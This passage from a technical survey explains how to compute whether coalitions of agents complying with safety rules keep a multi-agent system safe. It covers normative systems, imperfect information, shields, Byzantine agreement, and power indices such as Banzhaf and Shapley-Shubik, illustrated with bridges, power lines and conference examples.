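For example, two robots share a bridge that can carry only one of them at a time. Either the bridge is empty, only robot 1 is on it, only robot 2 is on it, or both are on it, which is unsafe. Neither robot may enter while the other is on the bridge.

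If only robot 1 follows the rule, the modeller deletes the transition in which robot 1 joins robot 2 on the bridge. The unsafe state is still reachable, because robot 1 can enter the empty bridge and robot 2 can then follow. The coalition {robot 1} therefore has value 0, and so does {robot 2}. If both robots follow the rule, the unsafe state is unreachable and the value is 1.

The worst-case procedure gives a different answer for the same bridge. Starting from an empty bridge, robot 1 can guarantee safety alone by never entering. Its value under the rule is 0 because the rule lets it enter when the bridge is empty. A low value may therefore result from the rule rather than from the coalition's limits. The rule cannot make a value too high, because Wu and colleagues prove that restricting a coalition's actions never lets that coalition, or a larger one, guarantee anything it could not before.

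### Rules about joint actions

Separate prohibitions for each agent cannot rule out only a dangerous combination of actions that are harmless separately. In an example by Wu and colleagues, two agents can each choose action 1 or action 2, and the designer wants to forbid only the case in which the first agent chooses 1 and the second chooses 2. Forbidding the first agent's action 1 also rules out the harmless case in which both choose 1, and forbidding the second agent's action 2 also rules out the harmless case in which both choose 2. No other prohibition removes the dangerous combination, so every solution also rules out something the agents could safely have done.

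Wu and colleagues respond with coalitional normative systems. Such a system consists of a coalition and, for each state, a list of joint actions that its members may not take. At least one joint action must remain legal in every state. The members negotiate before each choice to avoid the forbidden joint actions. Ordinary ATL cannot represent this negotiation, so Wu and colleagues adapt the logic without increasing the complexity of checking a formula.

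Finding a suitable joint rule can be much harder than checking one. Wu and colleagues show that deciding whether a coalition has a rule that meets an objective is NP-complete, even with a single agent, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. Their objectives can combine several demands, such as keeping one option open while closing another. For a safety constraint alone, the safe-set iteration already supplies the rule. In every state of the final set W, this rule forbids the joint actions that could lead out of W.

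A joint rule is also difficult to model when only some of the agents follow it. Suppose a warehouse forbids two forklifts to be in the same aisle at once, and only forklift 1 follows the rule. Dyrkolbotn and Kaźmierczak count a group as complying with a joint rule if the other agents could still act so that everyone's actions together are legal. By this definition, forklift 1 complies even when it enters the aisle, since forklift 2 could stay out. If forklift 2 enters too, both are in the aisle even though forklift 1 complied. To give every coalition a value, a modeller therefore has to specify what the rule requires of each coalition by itself, for example that a forklift may enter only after the other has confirmed that it will stay out.

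### What the members have to share

All these calculations treat the coalition as a single player. Its members actually choose separately, so a computed value is valid only if they can carry out the joint policy given what each member knows and can communicate to the others.

A coalition's members need a common plan even when they can all see everything. Suppose two cars have to take different lanes. They are safe if car 1 goes left and car 2 goes right, or the reverse. But if car 1 follows the first plan and car 2 the second, both go left and collide. The members therefore have to agree in advance on which of several equally good plans to use. If the plan relies on chance, such as a coin toss to choose lanes, they may also all have to see the same toss.

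Each member must also be able to work out its own part of the plan. In *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable*, Dima and Ţiplea (2011) express this by requiring an agent's strategy to choose the same action after any two histories the agent cannot tell apart. A member only needs to know enough about the state to choose the right action. In the junction example, car 1 can brake without knowing whether car 2 has stopped, because braking is the right choice in either case.

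Communication can give a member information it lacks. Suppose a truck has stopped in one of two lanes behind a bend, and a lookout on the hill can see which lane but an approaching driver cannot. The driver can be sure of avoiding the truck only if the lookout can report the lane by radio. Wrongly assuming that agents have full information can hide the contribution of an agent that only watches. In this example, that assumption would give the driver alone the value 1 and the lookout no contribution.

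A plan can sometimes replace both observation and communication. In *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Yang and Yoshida (2026) describe two agents on a small grid that cannot observe each other's position. The agents know where both start and follow a fixed sequence of moves that brings both to their targets. A model checker, a program that examines every possible run, computed a collision probability of 0. The plan relies on every move working as intended, since an agent that slipped could not warn the other.

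### When no general algorithm exists

The modeller can try to build limited information into the calculation from the start, but this makes the problem far harder. *Synthesis and Verification of Uniform Strategies* gives the complexity for agents without memory, which act only on what they currently observe. Depending on the variant of the logic, checking is complete for a class between Δ₂ᴾ and PSPACE, so it is at least as hard as an NP-complete problem.

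If the agents remember everything they have observed (perfect recall), no algorithm can solve the problem for every model. Alur and colleagues announced this result based on unpublished work by Mihalis Yannakakis. Dima and Ţiplea knew of no published proof, so they supplied one.

Their proof uses a plain safety constraint. For any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, they build a game with three agents and the formula ⟨⟨{1, 2}⟩⟩ □ ok. Agent 3, the outsider, chooses which cell of the machine's tape the play follows. Agents 1 and 2 each observe only one fact about the state, so they cannot tell certain neighbouring cells apart and must act alike in them. This links their choices across cells, so they can stay in "ok" states only by simulating the machine step by step, and they can do so forever exactly when the machine never halts. No algorithm can decide whether an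 arbitrary machine halts, so none can decide in general whether a coalition of two can keep a system safe.

*Decidability results for ATL∗ with imperfect information and perfect recall* (Berthon, Maubert and Murano, 2018) proves that checking is still possible for some classes of systems. One class is systems with hierarchical observation, where the agents can be ranked so that each observes at least as much as the agent below it. For a finite system, checking is also possible if the modeller limits the constraint to a fixed number of steps, because there are then finitely many histories and a computer could in principle try every strategy.

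Another remedy is to change the system so that the members share all their observations at every step. They then have a single view and can act as one player. The modeller can track the set of states that fit this view and apply the safe-set iteration to these sets. There can be many such sets, since even five states have 31 non-empty subsets. In Dima and Ţiplea's construction, agents 1 and 2 never share their observations.

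### Shields for several agents

A safe policy normally prescribes what agents do, but a designer may prefer to let them pursue their own tasks and intervene only when an action would be unsafe. A shield is a program that does this while the system runs, usually by removing unsafe actions from an agent's options before the agent chooses. Researchers use shields in reinforcement learning, where agents would otherwise have to take unsafe actions to learn to avoid them.

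With several agents, a central shield can check the whole joint action, but it needs a constant connection to all of them. Separate shields avoid the connection, but whether one agent's action is safe can depend on what the others do. Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this problem with two agents that each choose 0 or 1, where only the pair (1, 1) is unsafe. If each shield allows only actions that are safe whatever the other agent does, both agents must choose 0. They can then never play (1, 0), even if it is the best safe pair for the team.

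Their solution is a contract, a set of promises, one for each agent. If agent 2 promises always to choose 0, agent 1's shield can allow both options. Before training, a computer checks that the promises together imply the safety constraint and that the agents can keep them. This check is a stricter version of the safe-set iteration. A state stays in the set only if each agent can be given a list of allowed actions such that every combination of choices from the lists leads back into the set, so the agents can choose independently. Each agent must also be able to work out its own list from what it observes. During training, the system tries various approved contracts to see which earns the most reward, switching only between episodes.

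In one of the six test tasks, two agents stand on pressure plates to hold doors open while a third runs to a goal. The constraint is that the runner must always have a way back until it reaches the goal. Without promises, the runner's shield must account for the others stepping off, so it keeps the runner out of the doorways. If both of the other agents promise to stay until the runner reaches the goal, it can go through.

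Adalat and colleagues found that in three of the six tasks, including this one, the safety constraint could not be split into independent shields. In the other three, contracts earned more reward than independent shields and nearly as much as a centrally controlled team. The guarantee covers teams in which every agent runs its shield. If a holder is outside the coalition and walks off, the runner's shield has relied on a promise the holder never made. To use the method for a smaller coalition, the designer would have to drop the outsiders' promises and repeat the check with outsiders allowed to take any action.

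Yang and Yoshida's shields work without communication and with a limited view. Each agent's shield keeps track of the situations that fit what the agent has observed, and allows only actions that are permitted in all of them. Yang and Yoshida tested the shields on a four-by-four grid with nine obstacles, where agents chose at random among the allowed actions. The results for their less cautious shield are:

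| Agents | Range of view | Collision | Shield finds no safe action | All agents reach their targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | no shield | 72.7% | – | 27.3% |
| 2 | two cells | 0% | 0% | 92.9% |
| 2 | one cell | 0% | 0% | 90.6% |
| 2 | own cell only | 0% | 32.5% | 29.5% |
| 3 | no shield | 96.9% | – | 3.1% |
| 3 | two cells | 0% | 2.2% | 53.3% |
| 3 | one cell | 0% | 41.4% | 25.6% |

The range of view matters, even though it makes no apparent difference in the collision column. When two agents saw only their own cells, the shield ran out of actions it could guarantee to be safe in nearly a third of the runs. A real vehicle would still have to act at that point, so these runs should not count as safe without a tested fallback. A more cautious shield never ran out of actions, but mostly because it kept the agents where they were. With two agents, both reached their targets in only about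 5% of runs.

### Errors to look for

The most common flaw in a computed policy is that it needs information the coalition's members do not have. Such a policy gives a member different actions in two situations that the member cannot tell apart. If there are too many pairs of situations to check, a simulator can test the policy by passing each member only its own observations and messages. A failure rate well above the computed risk suggests that the calculation used information the members do not have.

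Failures that the model treats as independent may have a common cause. In the junction example, suppose the brakes fail only on ice, the junction is icy on 10% of days, and on those days every attempt by either car fails. Each attempt still fails with probability 0.1, but the risk is now 0.1 whether one car or both act safely, a thousand times the 0.0001 calculated for both.

The period that a value covers also needs checking. The risk of 0.01 applies to one meeting at the junction. If car 1 has 100 such meetings with independent risks, the probability of at least one collision is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A tolerance set for a year of driving therefore cannot be compared with a risk calculated for two attempts to brake.

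A rule can also pass the check because it leaves the agents stuck. If it forbids every transition out of a state, no path leads from there to an unsafe state, so the system counts as safe. In reality the agents would break the rule or stand still, which may itself be dangerous. After deleting transitions, the modeller should confirm that every state that is still reachable has a legal way to continue, and that the model allows "wait" only where an agent really can wait.

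## Finding which coalitions suffice

Once a modeller can compute the value of any coalition, the next task is to turn those values into a statement about who must comply, such as "at least one sensor and one valve have to work". Four agents have only 16 coalitions, but twenty have 1,048,576, which is too many for an operator to use as a list.

### Agents who must comply and agents who need not

Ågotnes and colleagues mention a system that will not overheat as long as at least one sensor works and either a relief valve or the automatic shutdown works. Suppose it has two sensors, two relief valves, one shutdown device and a logger that only records temperatures. Each device is an agent, and the coalition is the set of devices that work.

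- A sufficient coalition is minimal if it stops being sufficient when any one member leaves. This system has six minimal sufficient coalitions, each made up of one sensor and either one valve or the shutdown device.
- A set of agents is necessary if every coalition that keeps the system safe includes the whole set.
- An agent has a veto if it belongs to every sufficient coalition. No device has a veto here, but if an engineer removes one sensor, the other acquires one.
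- An agent's compliance never matters if the agent belongs to no minimal sufficient coalition. The logger is such an agent.

For a constraint such as "never overheat", the agents with a veto form the largest necessary set, but they may be too few to keep the system safe. In the conference example, guests a and b both have a veto, but if only they comply, c and d can take the two scanners and keep them, so b never gets one. Either c or d must also comply, so the minimal sufficient coalitions are {a, b, c} and {a, b, d}. If two sufficient coalitions share no members, like {A} and {B, C} on the power line with fixed actions, nobody has a veto.

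Ågotnes and colleagues also point out a conflict between restricting agents as little as possible and tolerating non-compliance. If every prohibition in a rule is necessary for the objective, every agent the rule binds has a veto. A designer who wants the system to survive a few violations must therefore forbid more than would be necessary if everyone obeyed.

### Names, numbers and conditions

The 2008 paper describes robustness in three ways. A designer can name the agents whose compliance is enough, count how many agents have to comply, or state a logical condition on who complies. *Robust normative systems and a logic of norm compliance* (Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge, 2009) develops these three descriptions further.

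Ågotnes and colleagues use a strict definition of sufficiency when they name specific agents. A coalition C is sufficient if the objective holds whenever every member of C complies, regardless of which other agents comply. This definition suits a designer who can rely on C but does not know who else will comply.

A rule is k-sufficient if the objective holds whenever at least k agents comply, whoever they are. It is k-necessary if the objective never holds when fewer than k comply, and k-robust if it is both. The resilience of a rule is the largest number of agents that can ignore it, whoever they are, without defeating the objective.

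The conference rule has resilience 0, because the objective fails if guest a alone ignores the rule. If a leaves the conference, any two of the remaining three guests are enough to achieve the objective, so the resilience is 1. In another variant, all four guests need only a computer, and there are three computers. If two guests never release theirs, the other two can share the third computer, but if three guests do this, the fourth never gets one. That rule is therefore 2-robust and has resilience 2.

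Counting agents alone can be misleading if the agents differ. The original conference rule is not 3-sufficient, although two of the four possible coalitions of three agents suffice. It is also not k-robust for any k.

A logical condition can describe any pattern. For the system that must not overheat, it is

(at least one sensor) and (at least one valve, or the shutdown device).

The condition has to be exact, meaning that a coalition succeeds if and only if it meets the condition. A modeller can always write such a condition by listing the successful coalitions, but the list can grow exponentially with the number of agents. On the power line, the condition "A, or B with at least one of C and D" describes all 11 coalitions that suffice under fixed actions.

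The 2009 paper adds a logic for such claims, so that a model checker can test them. The formula [P]φ means that φ holds whenever a coalition that meets condition P complies. The logic can also describe cases where C complies from the start and D joins after a certain number of steps, but not cases where an agent complies for a while and then stops.

### How hard the questions are

The difficulty depends on the objective. The middle column of the table below gives the results of Ågotnes and colleagues for objectives in general. The right-hand column gives the work needed when the objective is to never enter an unsafe state. In that column, the entry for a named coalition also comes from Ågotnes and colleagues, and the others follow from the argument in the section on extra members below and from the safe-set iteration.

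| Question | Any objective | "Never unsafe" |
|---|---|---|
| Is coalition C sufficient? | co-NP-complete | one check |
| Is every member of C necessary? | co-NP-complete | one check per member |
| Are any k agents sufficient? | co-NP-complete | one check for each coalition of k agents |
| Is there a rule for which C is sufficient? | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | one run of the safe-set iteration |

One counterexample proves that the answer to a co-NP-complete question is no, but no known algorithm finds a counterexample quickly in every case. For example, one larger coalition under which the objective fails refutes the claim that C is sufficient. Testing whether a logical condition is exact is also co-NP-complete. Σ₂ᵖ-complete questions are harder still under standard assumptions, because the modeller has to find a rule and then show that it has no counterexample.

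Checking that every coalition of k agents can enforce a safety constraint can require many tests. With twenty agents and k = 10, there are 184,756 coalitions to test. If the agents are interchangeable and the rule treats them alike, testing one coalition of each size is enough.

### Members that choose among legal actions

In these definitions, a member obeys the rule but may take any action the rule allows. A coalition can do better by planning which of the allowed actions its members take. In the bridge example, robot 1 can obey the rule and also decide never to enter.

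*Reasoning under Compliance Assumptions in Normative Multiagent Systems* (Knobbout and Dastani, 2012) extends ATL to cover this case. A formula can express that a coalition has a rule-abiding strategy that secures the objective, given an assumption about how far the outsiders obey. The assumption may be that they all obey, that they all disobey, that they do as they like, or something in between, such as that at every moment at least one outsider obeys the rules addressed to it. Agents in this model move simultaneously, whereas in the model of Ågotnes and colleagues each transition belongs to a single agent.

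In their example, two trains are at opposite ends of a tunnel with room for one. Each can wait or go, and they crash if both go at once. A rule forbids train 2 to wait until train 1 has gone through. If train 2 obeys, train 1 can let it pass and then go, so train 1 is certain to get through safely. Train 2 is not, because the rule makes it go and train 1 may go at the same moment. Without the rule, train 2 could at least prevent a crash by waiting. The modeller should therefore ask whether an agent's compliance protects that agent or only the others.

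### When an extra member does harm

If a coalition guarantees an objective that must hold on every path, such as "never unsafe", by following a rule, the guarantee still holds when more agents follow the rule. Each additional agent that complies removes the transitions that the rule forbids for that agent and adds none, so every remaining path was already possible and already met the objective.

This property, called monotonicity, makes the strict definition of sufficiency equivalent to the simple one, so a modeller who has shown that C keeps the system safe does not have to test the larger coalitions.

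The proof does not work for objectives that require something to remain possible. Suppose a building must always have an open exit, but one guard has instructions to lock the east door at night and another has instructions to lock the west door. Either guard can comply without closing the last exit, but if both comply, nobody can get out.

With objectives of this kind, an agent can have a veto by definition even though the system can do without it. In one example by Ågotnes and colleagues, agent a has a veto because it belongs to every sufficient coalition, yet the objective also holds when only b complies. The coalition {b} is not sufficient in the strict sense, because the objective fails if c also complies.

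Monotonicity can also fail when compliance means doing a particular thing, not just refraining from something. *Big, but not unruly* describes a system in which every agent works on one of two tasks, and task 1 succeeds if 80 to 90% of the agents work on it. Suppose there are ten agents, a rule tells everyone to work on task 1, and those who ignore it work on task 2. Task 1 then succeeds if eight or nine agents comply but fails if all ten do. No coalition is sufficient in the strict sense, because the coalition of all ten contains every other coalition and fails. A safety constraint with an upper and a lower limit can behave the same way, for instance if ten pumps have to keep a reservoir's water level between two marks.

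The two-sentence proof does not apply here because a new complier replaces one action with another. Under the worst-case assumption, outsiders could choose task 1 anyway, so even a coalition of eight could not guarantee success. Eight agents appear to suffice only under the fixed-action assumption.

A rule that gives different agents different instructions can solve the problem. Both tasks succeed together only if exactly eight agents work on task 1 and two on task 2. Suppose six of the ten can watch the others and coordinate. If the other four all choose task 2, only six agents remain for task 1, two fewer than it needs. The paper's solution is to forbid two of those four from choosing task 2. At most two of the four can then choose it, and the six can see how many did and divide themselves to reach the required split. This is beta-effectivity because the six must move after the others.

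Under the fixed-policy assumption, adding a member can do harm because of how outsiders react. For example, when D throttles, their reaction raises the load on the power line from 14 to 16 units. A line rated for 15 units would be safe with no coalition but would fail once D complied.

### Agreement when some agents are faulty

Members of a coalition sometimes have to agree on a fact, such as a reactor's temperature when their sensors give different readings, before they can act safely. An outsider can disrupt this by sending different messages to different members. In *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980) worked out how many faulty processors such a group can tolerate.

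They require all the correct processors to end up with the same list of values, one for each processor. For every correct processor, the list must show the value that it really holds. If processors can send only unsigned messages to one another, this is possible with n processors, of which up to m are faulty, exactly when

n ≥ 3m + 1.

The correct processors must therefore make up more than two thirds of the total. Four processors can tolerate one fault, seven can tolerate two, and ten can tolerate three. This result covers the worst case, in which a faulty processor may send any message.

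In *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982) retell the problem as a story about an army, and faults of this kind are now called Byzantine. A commander sends an order to his lieutenants. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he sent.

With a commander and two lieutenants, a single traitor is enough to defeat any method:

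1. Suppose the commander is loyal and orders an attack, but lieutenant 2 is a traitor and tells lieutenant 1 that the order was to retreat. Lieutenant 1 has to attack, because the commander is loyal.
2. Now suppose the commander is the traitor. He tells lieutenant 1 to attack and lieutenant 2 to retreat, and lieutenant 2 truthfully reports an order to retreat. Lieutenant 1 receives the same messages as before, so he attacks again.
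3. By the same reasoning, lieutenant 2 has to obey the order to retreat that he received. The two loyal lieutenants therefore do different things.

Lamport and colleagues warn that informal arguments about such methods are often wrong, and refer to the earlier paper for a rigorous proof, which holds however many rounds of messages the processors exchange. The result for larger groups follows from the case of three. If some method could handle m traitors among 3m generals, three generals could each simulate m of them and so handle one traitor among three, which is impossible. The same limit applies to approximate agreement, where the generals only have to attack within ten minutes of one another.

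Adding a fourth general lets the group tolerate one traitor. The commander sends his order to three lieutenants, each lieutenant passes on what he received to the other two, and each follows the majority of the three versions he has. If one lieutenant lies, each of the other two has two correct versions out of three. If the commander lies, all three lieutenants are loyal and hold the same three versions, so they reach the same decision.

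Signed messages remove this limit and make agreement possible with any number of faults. In Pease and colleagues' version, each message carries a code that only its original sender could have produced. A faulty processor can still lie about its own value or withhold a message, but it cannot alter another processor's message. In the case of three generals, lieutenant 2 can no longer forge an order to retreat. If the commander signs two contradictory orders, the lieutenants can show them to each other and both fall back on a default.

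Correct controllers can agree on false values. If three of five thermometers are faulty, signatures let the correct controllers agree on the same five readings, but most of those readings may be false. A system that acts on the majority still needs more correct thermometers than faulty ones.

Lamport and colleagues also assume that every message arrives, that the receiver knows who sent it, and that a general can tell when a message has not been sent. The two-thirds threshold may therefore not hold in a network that can lose or delay messages.

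Agreement is also an unusual case for monotonicity, because the constraint applies only to the correct processors. With three processors and unsigned messages, one correct processor trivially satisfies the constraint, two cannot guarantee agreement, and three can.

### Searching for small coalitions

Each test computes whether one coalition can keep the system safe, under the chosen assumption about how agents outside it behave. If monotonicity holds, testing a few of the largest coalitions can rule out many smaller ones, because when a coalition fails, all of its subsets fail too.

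1. Test the coalition of all agents. If it fails, no coalition suffices.
2. Remove each agent in turn, putting it back before removing the next. If the others fail without it, it has a veto.
3. Test the agents with a veto as a coalition of their own. If they suffice, they are the only minimal sufficient coalition and the search is over.
4. Otherwise, start again from all agents and remove them one at a time, leaving an agent out for good if the rest still suffice. The coalition left at the end is minimal.

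For twenty agents this takes at most 42 tests. However, step 2 does not show which agents are irrelevant. On the power line with fixed actions, any three of the four agents suffice, so no agent has a veto, yet every agent belongs to some minimal sufficient coalition.

Step 4 can also miss a smaller coalition, because the result depends on the order of removal. If the operator of the power line removes A first, the remaining agents B, C and D still suffice. The operator can then remove C but neither B nor D, so the search ends with {B, D}, although A could have protected the line alone. Repeating the search in several random orders makes such a miss less likely but does not rule it out.

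The modeller can be certain of finding the smallest sufficient coalition by testing each agent alone, then every pair, and so on until a coalition suffices. With twenty agents, this takes at most 6,195 tests if the smallest sufficient coalition has four members. The number of tests grows quickly with the size of that coalition.

A more efficient method starts from the ways the system can fail. Reliability engineers call a set of components a cut set if the system fails whenever all of them fail. Here, a cut set is a set of agents whose non-compliance makes the system unsafe even if everyone else complies. A sufficient coalition must include at least one agent from every cut set. For the system that must not overheat, one minimal cut set consists of the two sensors, and the other consists of the two valves and the shutdown device.

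The modeller keeps a list of the cut sets found so far and tests a smallest coalition that includes at least one agent from each. If the test fails, the agents outside the coalition form a new cut set. The modeller shrinks this set by moving agents into the coalition one at a time, as long as the system stays unsafe, and adds the result to the list.

On the power line with fixed actions, the search begins with the empty coalition, which fails, and shrinking gives the cut set {A, B}. If the modeller next tries {B}, the load is 11, so {B} also fails, and the new cut set is {A, C, D}. A is the only agent in both cut sets, and {A} passes the test. Every sufficient coalition must include a member of each cut set on the list, so no smaller coalition is sufficient. Finding a smallest coalition that includes a member of each listed cut set is NP-hard in general, but it requires no further runs of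 the safety model.

A full list of minimal coalitions may be too long to be useful. If any ten of twenty agents suffice, there are 184,756 minimal coalitions, and the modeller should report the condition "at least ten agents" instead.

Without monotonicity, the search from the top can give a false answer at the first step. In the example with ten agents and two tasks, all ten together fail at task 1, although any eight or nine succeed. To check for this, the modeller can take a coalition that works, add the remaining agents in random order and test after each addition. If any test fails, larger coalitions can be worse, and the modeller has to test coalitions of every size.

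## Measuring how much each agent's compliance matters

An operator who knows which coalitions suffice may still have to decide which agents to watch most closely. On the power line with fixed actions, checking for vetoes and irrelevant agents does not distinguish A from D, but a power index does, by counting how often each agent's compliance turns an insufficient coalition into a sufficient one.

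### Two ways of counting

The Banzhaf score of agent i, or s_i, is its number of swings, that is, the number of insufficient coalitions that become sufficient when i joins. With n agents, there are 2ⁿ⁻¹ coalitions that i could join. Two further quantities follow from the score:

Banzhaf measure of i = s_i / 2ⁿ⁻¹,

Banzhaf index of i = s_i / (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_n).

The Banzhaf measure is the share of coalitions in which agent i's joining is decisive (a swing), and the Banzhaf index is i's share of all agents' swings. These names vary. In *Approximating power indices*, Bachrach, Markakis and colleagues (2009) call the measure the "Banzhaf index" and the index the "normalized Banzhaf index".

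The Shapley-Shubik index averages over orders instead of coalitions. Suppose the agents join one at a time. In every order, one agent is pivotal, meaning that the coalition first suffices when that agent joins. (This assumes that adding members never does harm.) An agent's index is the share of all n! orders in which it is pivotal:

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

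The sum covers every coalition S without i. The members of S can arrive before i in |S|! orders, and the remaining agents can arrive after i in (n − |S| − 1)! orders. With graded values such as probabilities, the same formula gives the Shapley value.

On the power line with fixed actions, throttling saves 4, 3, 2 and 1 units for A, B, C and D, and a coalition needs to save 4. The results are:

| Agent | Coalitions that become sufficient when it joins | Banzhaf score | Banzhaf measure | Banzhaf index | Shapley-Shubik index |
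|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | the empty coalition, {B}, {C}, {D}, {C, D} | 5 | 5/8 | 0.5 | 7/12 |
| B | {C}, {D}, {C, D} | 3 | 3/8 | 0.3 | 3/12 |
| C | {B} | 1 | 1/8 | 0.1 | 1/12 |
| D | {B} | 1 | 1/8 | 0.1 | 1/12 |

C saves twice as much as D but has no more power, because B needs only 1 more unit and either C or D can supply it. A scores higher on the Shapley-Shubik index because it can protect the line alone. Its swing from the empty coalition accounts for 6 of the 24 orders, while each other swing in the table accounts for 2.

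### The same agents under other assumptions

Changing the assumption about outsiders changes the indices, and even the ranking:

| Assumption | Index | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed actions | Banzhaf | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Fixed actions | Shapley-Shubik | 0.58 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Fixed policy (1 unit more than usual) | both | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Worst case (6 units) | both | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

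C ties with D in the first case and with B in the second. An operator who uses these figures to place a single monitoring device has therefore already made an assumption about outsiders.

The Banzhaf index can also mislead in comparisons between models. B has three swings under each of the three assumptions, so its measure is always 3/8, but its index falls from 0.30 to 0.25 because the total number of swings rises from 10 to 12. The measure is better for judging whether an agent's compliance has become more or less decisive.

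### What each average assumes about compliance

The Banzhaf measure equals the probability that i's compliance is decisive if every other agent complies independently with probability 1/2. That assumption poorly describes equipment that nearly always works. *Influence and interaction indexes for pseudo-Boolean functions* (2012) describes a weighted version that uses each component's actual reliability. When every component has reliability 1/2, the weighted version equals the ordinary measure, which reliability engineers call the Birnbaum structural measure.

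Suppose each agent on the power line, with fixed actions, complies with probability 0.9. A is then decisive with probability 0.109, B with probability 0.099, and C and D with probability 0.009 each. B is now almost as important as A, because when A's failure causes an overload, B has usually failed too.

Unequal reliabilities can reverse the ranking. If A complies only half the time, B 99% of the time, and C and D 90% of the time, A is decisive with probability 0.02 and B with probability 0.495. The probability that the line holds would fall from 99% to 98% if A never complied, and to 50% if B never did. The operator should therefore watch B, even though A has the higher index.

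The Shapley-Shubik index is based on a different assumption about compliance. It is the probability that agent i is decisive when all the others comply with the same probability, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. This may suit devices from one manufacturer, which could all turn out good or bad together. The Banzhaf measure suits agents that decide independently and about which the modeller knows nothing.

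*Computing system signatures through reliability functions* (2012) notes that when component lifetimes are independent and follow the same distribution, the Shapley value equals the Barlow-Proschan index, which is the probability that a given component's failure is the one that brings the system down. If the four throttling devices fail one by one in random order, the probability that A's failure is the one that overloads the line is 7/12.

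*Operation comfort vs. the importance of system components* (Szajowski and Średnicka, 2021) sets out how the two fields correspond: a component is an agent, and a path set, a set of components that keeps the system running, is a sufficient coalition. The paper distinguishes structural measures, which depend only on a component's place in the system, from reliability measures, which also use the probability that each component works. A designer without compliance data can calculate only the structural measures.

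### Power under a system of prohibitions

*Power in Normative Systems* (Ågotnes, van der Hoek, Tennenholtz and Wooldridge, 2009) applies both indices to agents bound by a rule. A coalition has value 1 if the objective holds once its members' forbidden transitions are deleted, so the indices measure how pivotal each agent's compliance is. A designer can use them to spread power evenly and avoid single points of failure.

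In the paper's example, three agents pass a resource among themselves. The agents' Banzhaf and Shapley-Shubik indices depend on the objective. For one objective, agent 1 has a Banzhaf index of 3/5 but a Shapley-Shubik index of 2/3.

These figures arise when agent 1 must comply together with at least one of the others. Agent 1 then has three swings and each of the others has one, which gives 3/5. It is pivotal when it joins second or third, which happens in four of the six orders and gives 2/3. The same figures also arise when agent 1 suffices alone and the other two suffice together. The system is certain to fail without agent 1 only in the first case, so a designer cannot tell from a high index whether an agent has a veto.

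Example 2 in the paper gives two agents a Shapley-Shubik index of 1/5 each, which is a misprint for 1/2, the value in Theorem 8. The two agents are interchangeable and hold all the power, so one of the two is pivotal in any given order, and swapping them makes the other pivotal. Each is therefore pivotal in half the orders.

Computing the indices is #P-complete. Problems in #P involve counting solutions, and the complete ones are at least as hard as any NP-complete problem. Computing the indices exactly may therefore be infeasible for a large group unless the rule's structure simplifies the calculation.

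The paper identifies two helpful cases, minimal norms and bridge norms. In a minimal norm, every prohibition is necessary for the objective. So if the norm binds k agents, each is decisive only when the other k − 1 already comply, and each has an index of 1/k on both measures.

In graph theory, a bridge is a link whose removal cuts a graph in two. Suppose every route to the unsafe states crosses the same bridge, and the rule forbids only that crossing. The agent that controls the bridge has an index of 1 and everyone else has 0. If every route crosses several bridges in a row, each controlled by a different agent, and the rule forbids all these crossings, any one of those agents can enforce the constraint alone by complying, so they share the power equally. In both cases, the modeller can read the indices off the graph without listing coalitions.

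### Choosing an index by its properties

*Dimensions of Power* (Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) compares several indices by the properties they satisfy. The guide is for people who explain an AI system's output by scoring its inputs, but the properties apply to any coalitional game. The simplest measure it covers is the leave-one-out effect, which is the value of the coalition of all agents minus its value without i. It also covers the Owen value, a version of the Shapley value for agents that belong to groups. In the table, "Banzhaf" means the measure, not the index.

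| Property | Leave-one-out | Shapley | Banzhaf | Owen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The scores add up to the value of the coalition of all agents | no | yes | no | yes |
| Interchangeable agents get equal scores | yes | yes | yes | no |
| An agent that never changes a coalition's value scores 0 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Somebody scores more than 0, if the value is not always 0 and extra members never do harm | no | yes | yes | yes |
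| The score equals the effect of removing the agent from the coalition of all agents | yes | no | no | no |

No column satisfies every property, so the choice depends on the operator's decision. If all four agents on the power line already comply and the operator wants to know whether one may stop, the leave-one-out effect is the right measure. With fixed actions it is 0 for every agent, because any three suffice, so the operator can excuse any one of them, including A. But these zeros don't help the operator decide where to put a backup, because they don't reflect what happens after two or three failures. The Shapley-Shubik and Banzhaf figures account for those cases.

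The two kinds of score can also differ greatly when values are graded. In the junction example, each car alone has a value of 0.99, and both together have a value of 0.9999. Each car's Shapley value is about 0.5, but removing one car from the pair lowers the value by only 0.0099.

Scores that add up to the total are useful for dividing a fixed budget, such as hours of inspection. The Banzhaf measures on the power line with fixed actions add up to 1.25, so the operator would have to rescale them, but the rescaled measure does not satisfy the transfer axiom. *Importance in systems with interval decisions* (2018) notes that the Shapley-Shubik index and the unscaled Banzhaf measure both satisfy it. For two safety constraints, the axiom requires an agent's scores on each constraint to add up to the same total as its scores for securing both and for securing at least one. A modeller who has calculated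 three of these scores can therefore get the fourth by subtraction. Only the Shapley-Shubik index satisfies the transfer axiom together with the first three properties in the table.

When adding a member can do harm, even the Shapley value can fail to show that compliance matters. This happens with the ten agents whose task succeeds only if eight or nine of them comply. In every order, the eighth agent to join makes the task succeed and the tenth makes it fail again. Each agent is equally likely to be in either position, so every Shapley value is 0. The Banzhaf measure is (36 − 1)/512, or about 0.07, because each agent would make 36 coalitions succeed and one fail. A modeller should therefore report gains and losses separately in such a case.

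### Agents that belong to groups

Groups matter when some agents are likely to join together, for example because one supplier installs their devices. The Owen value considers only the orders in which each group's members arrive consecutively. It divides the value first among the groups and then among the members of each group.

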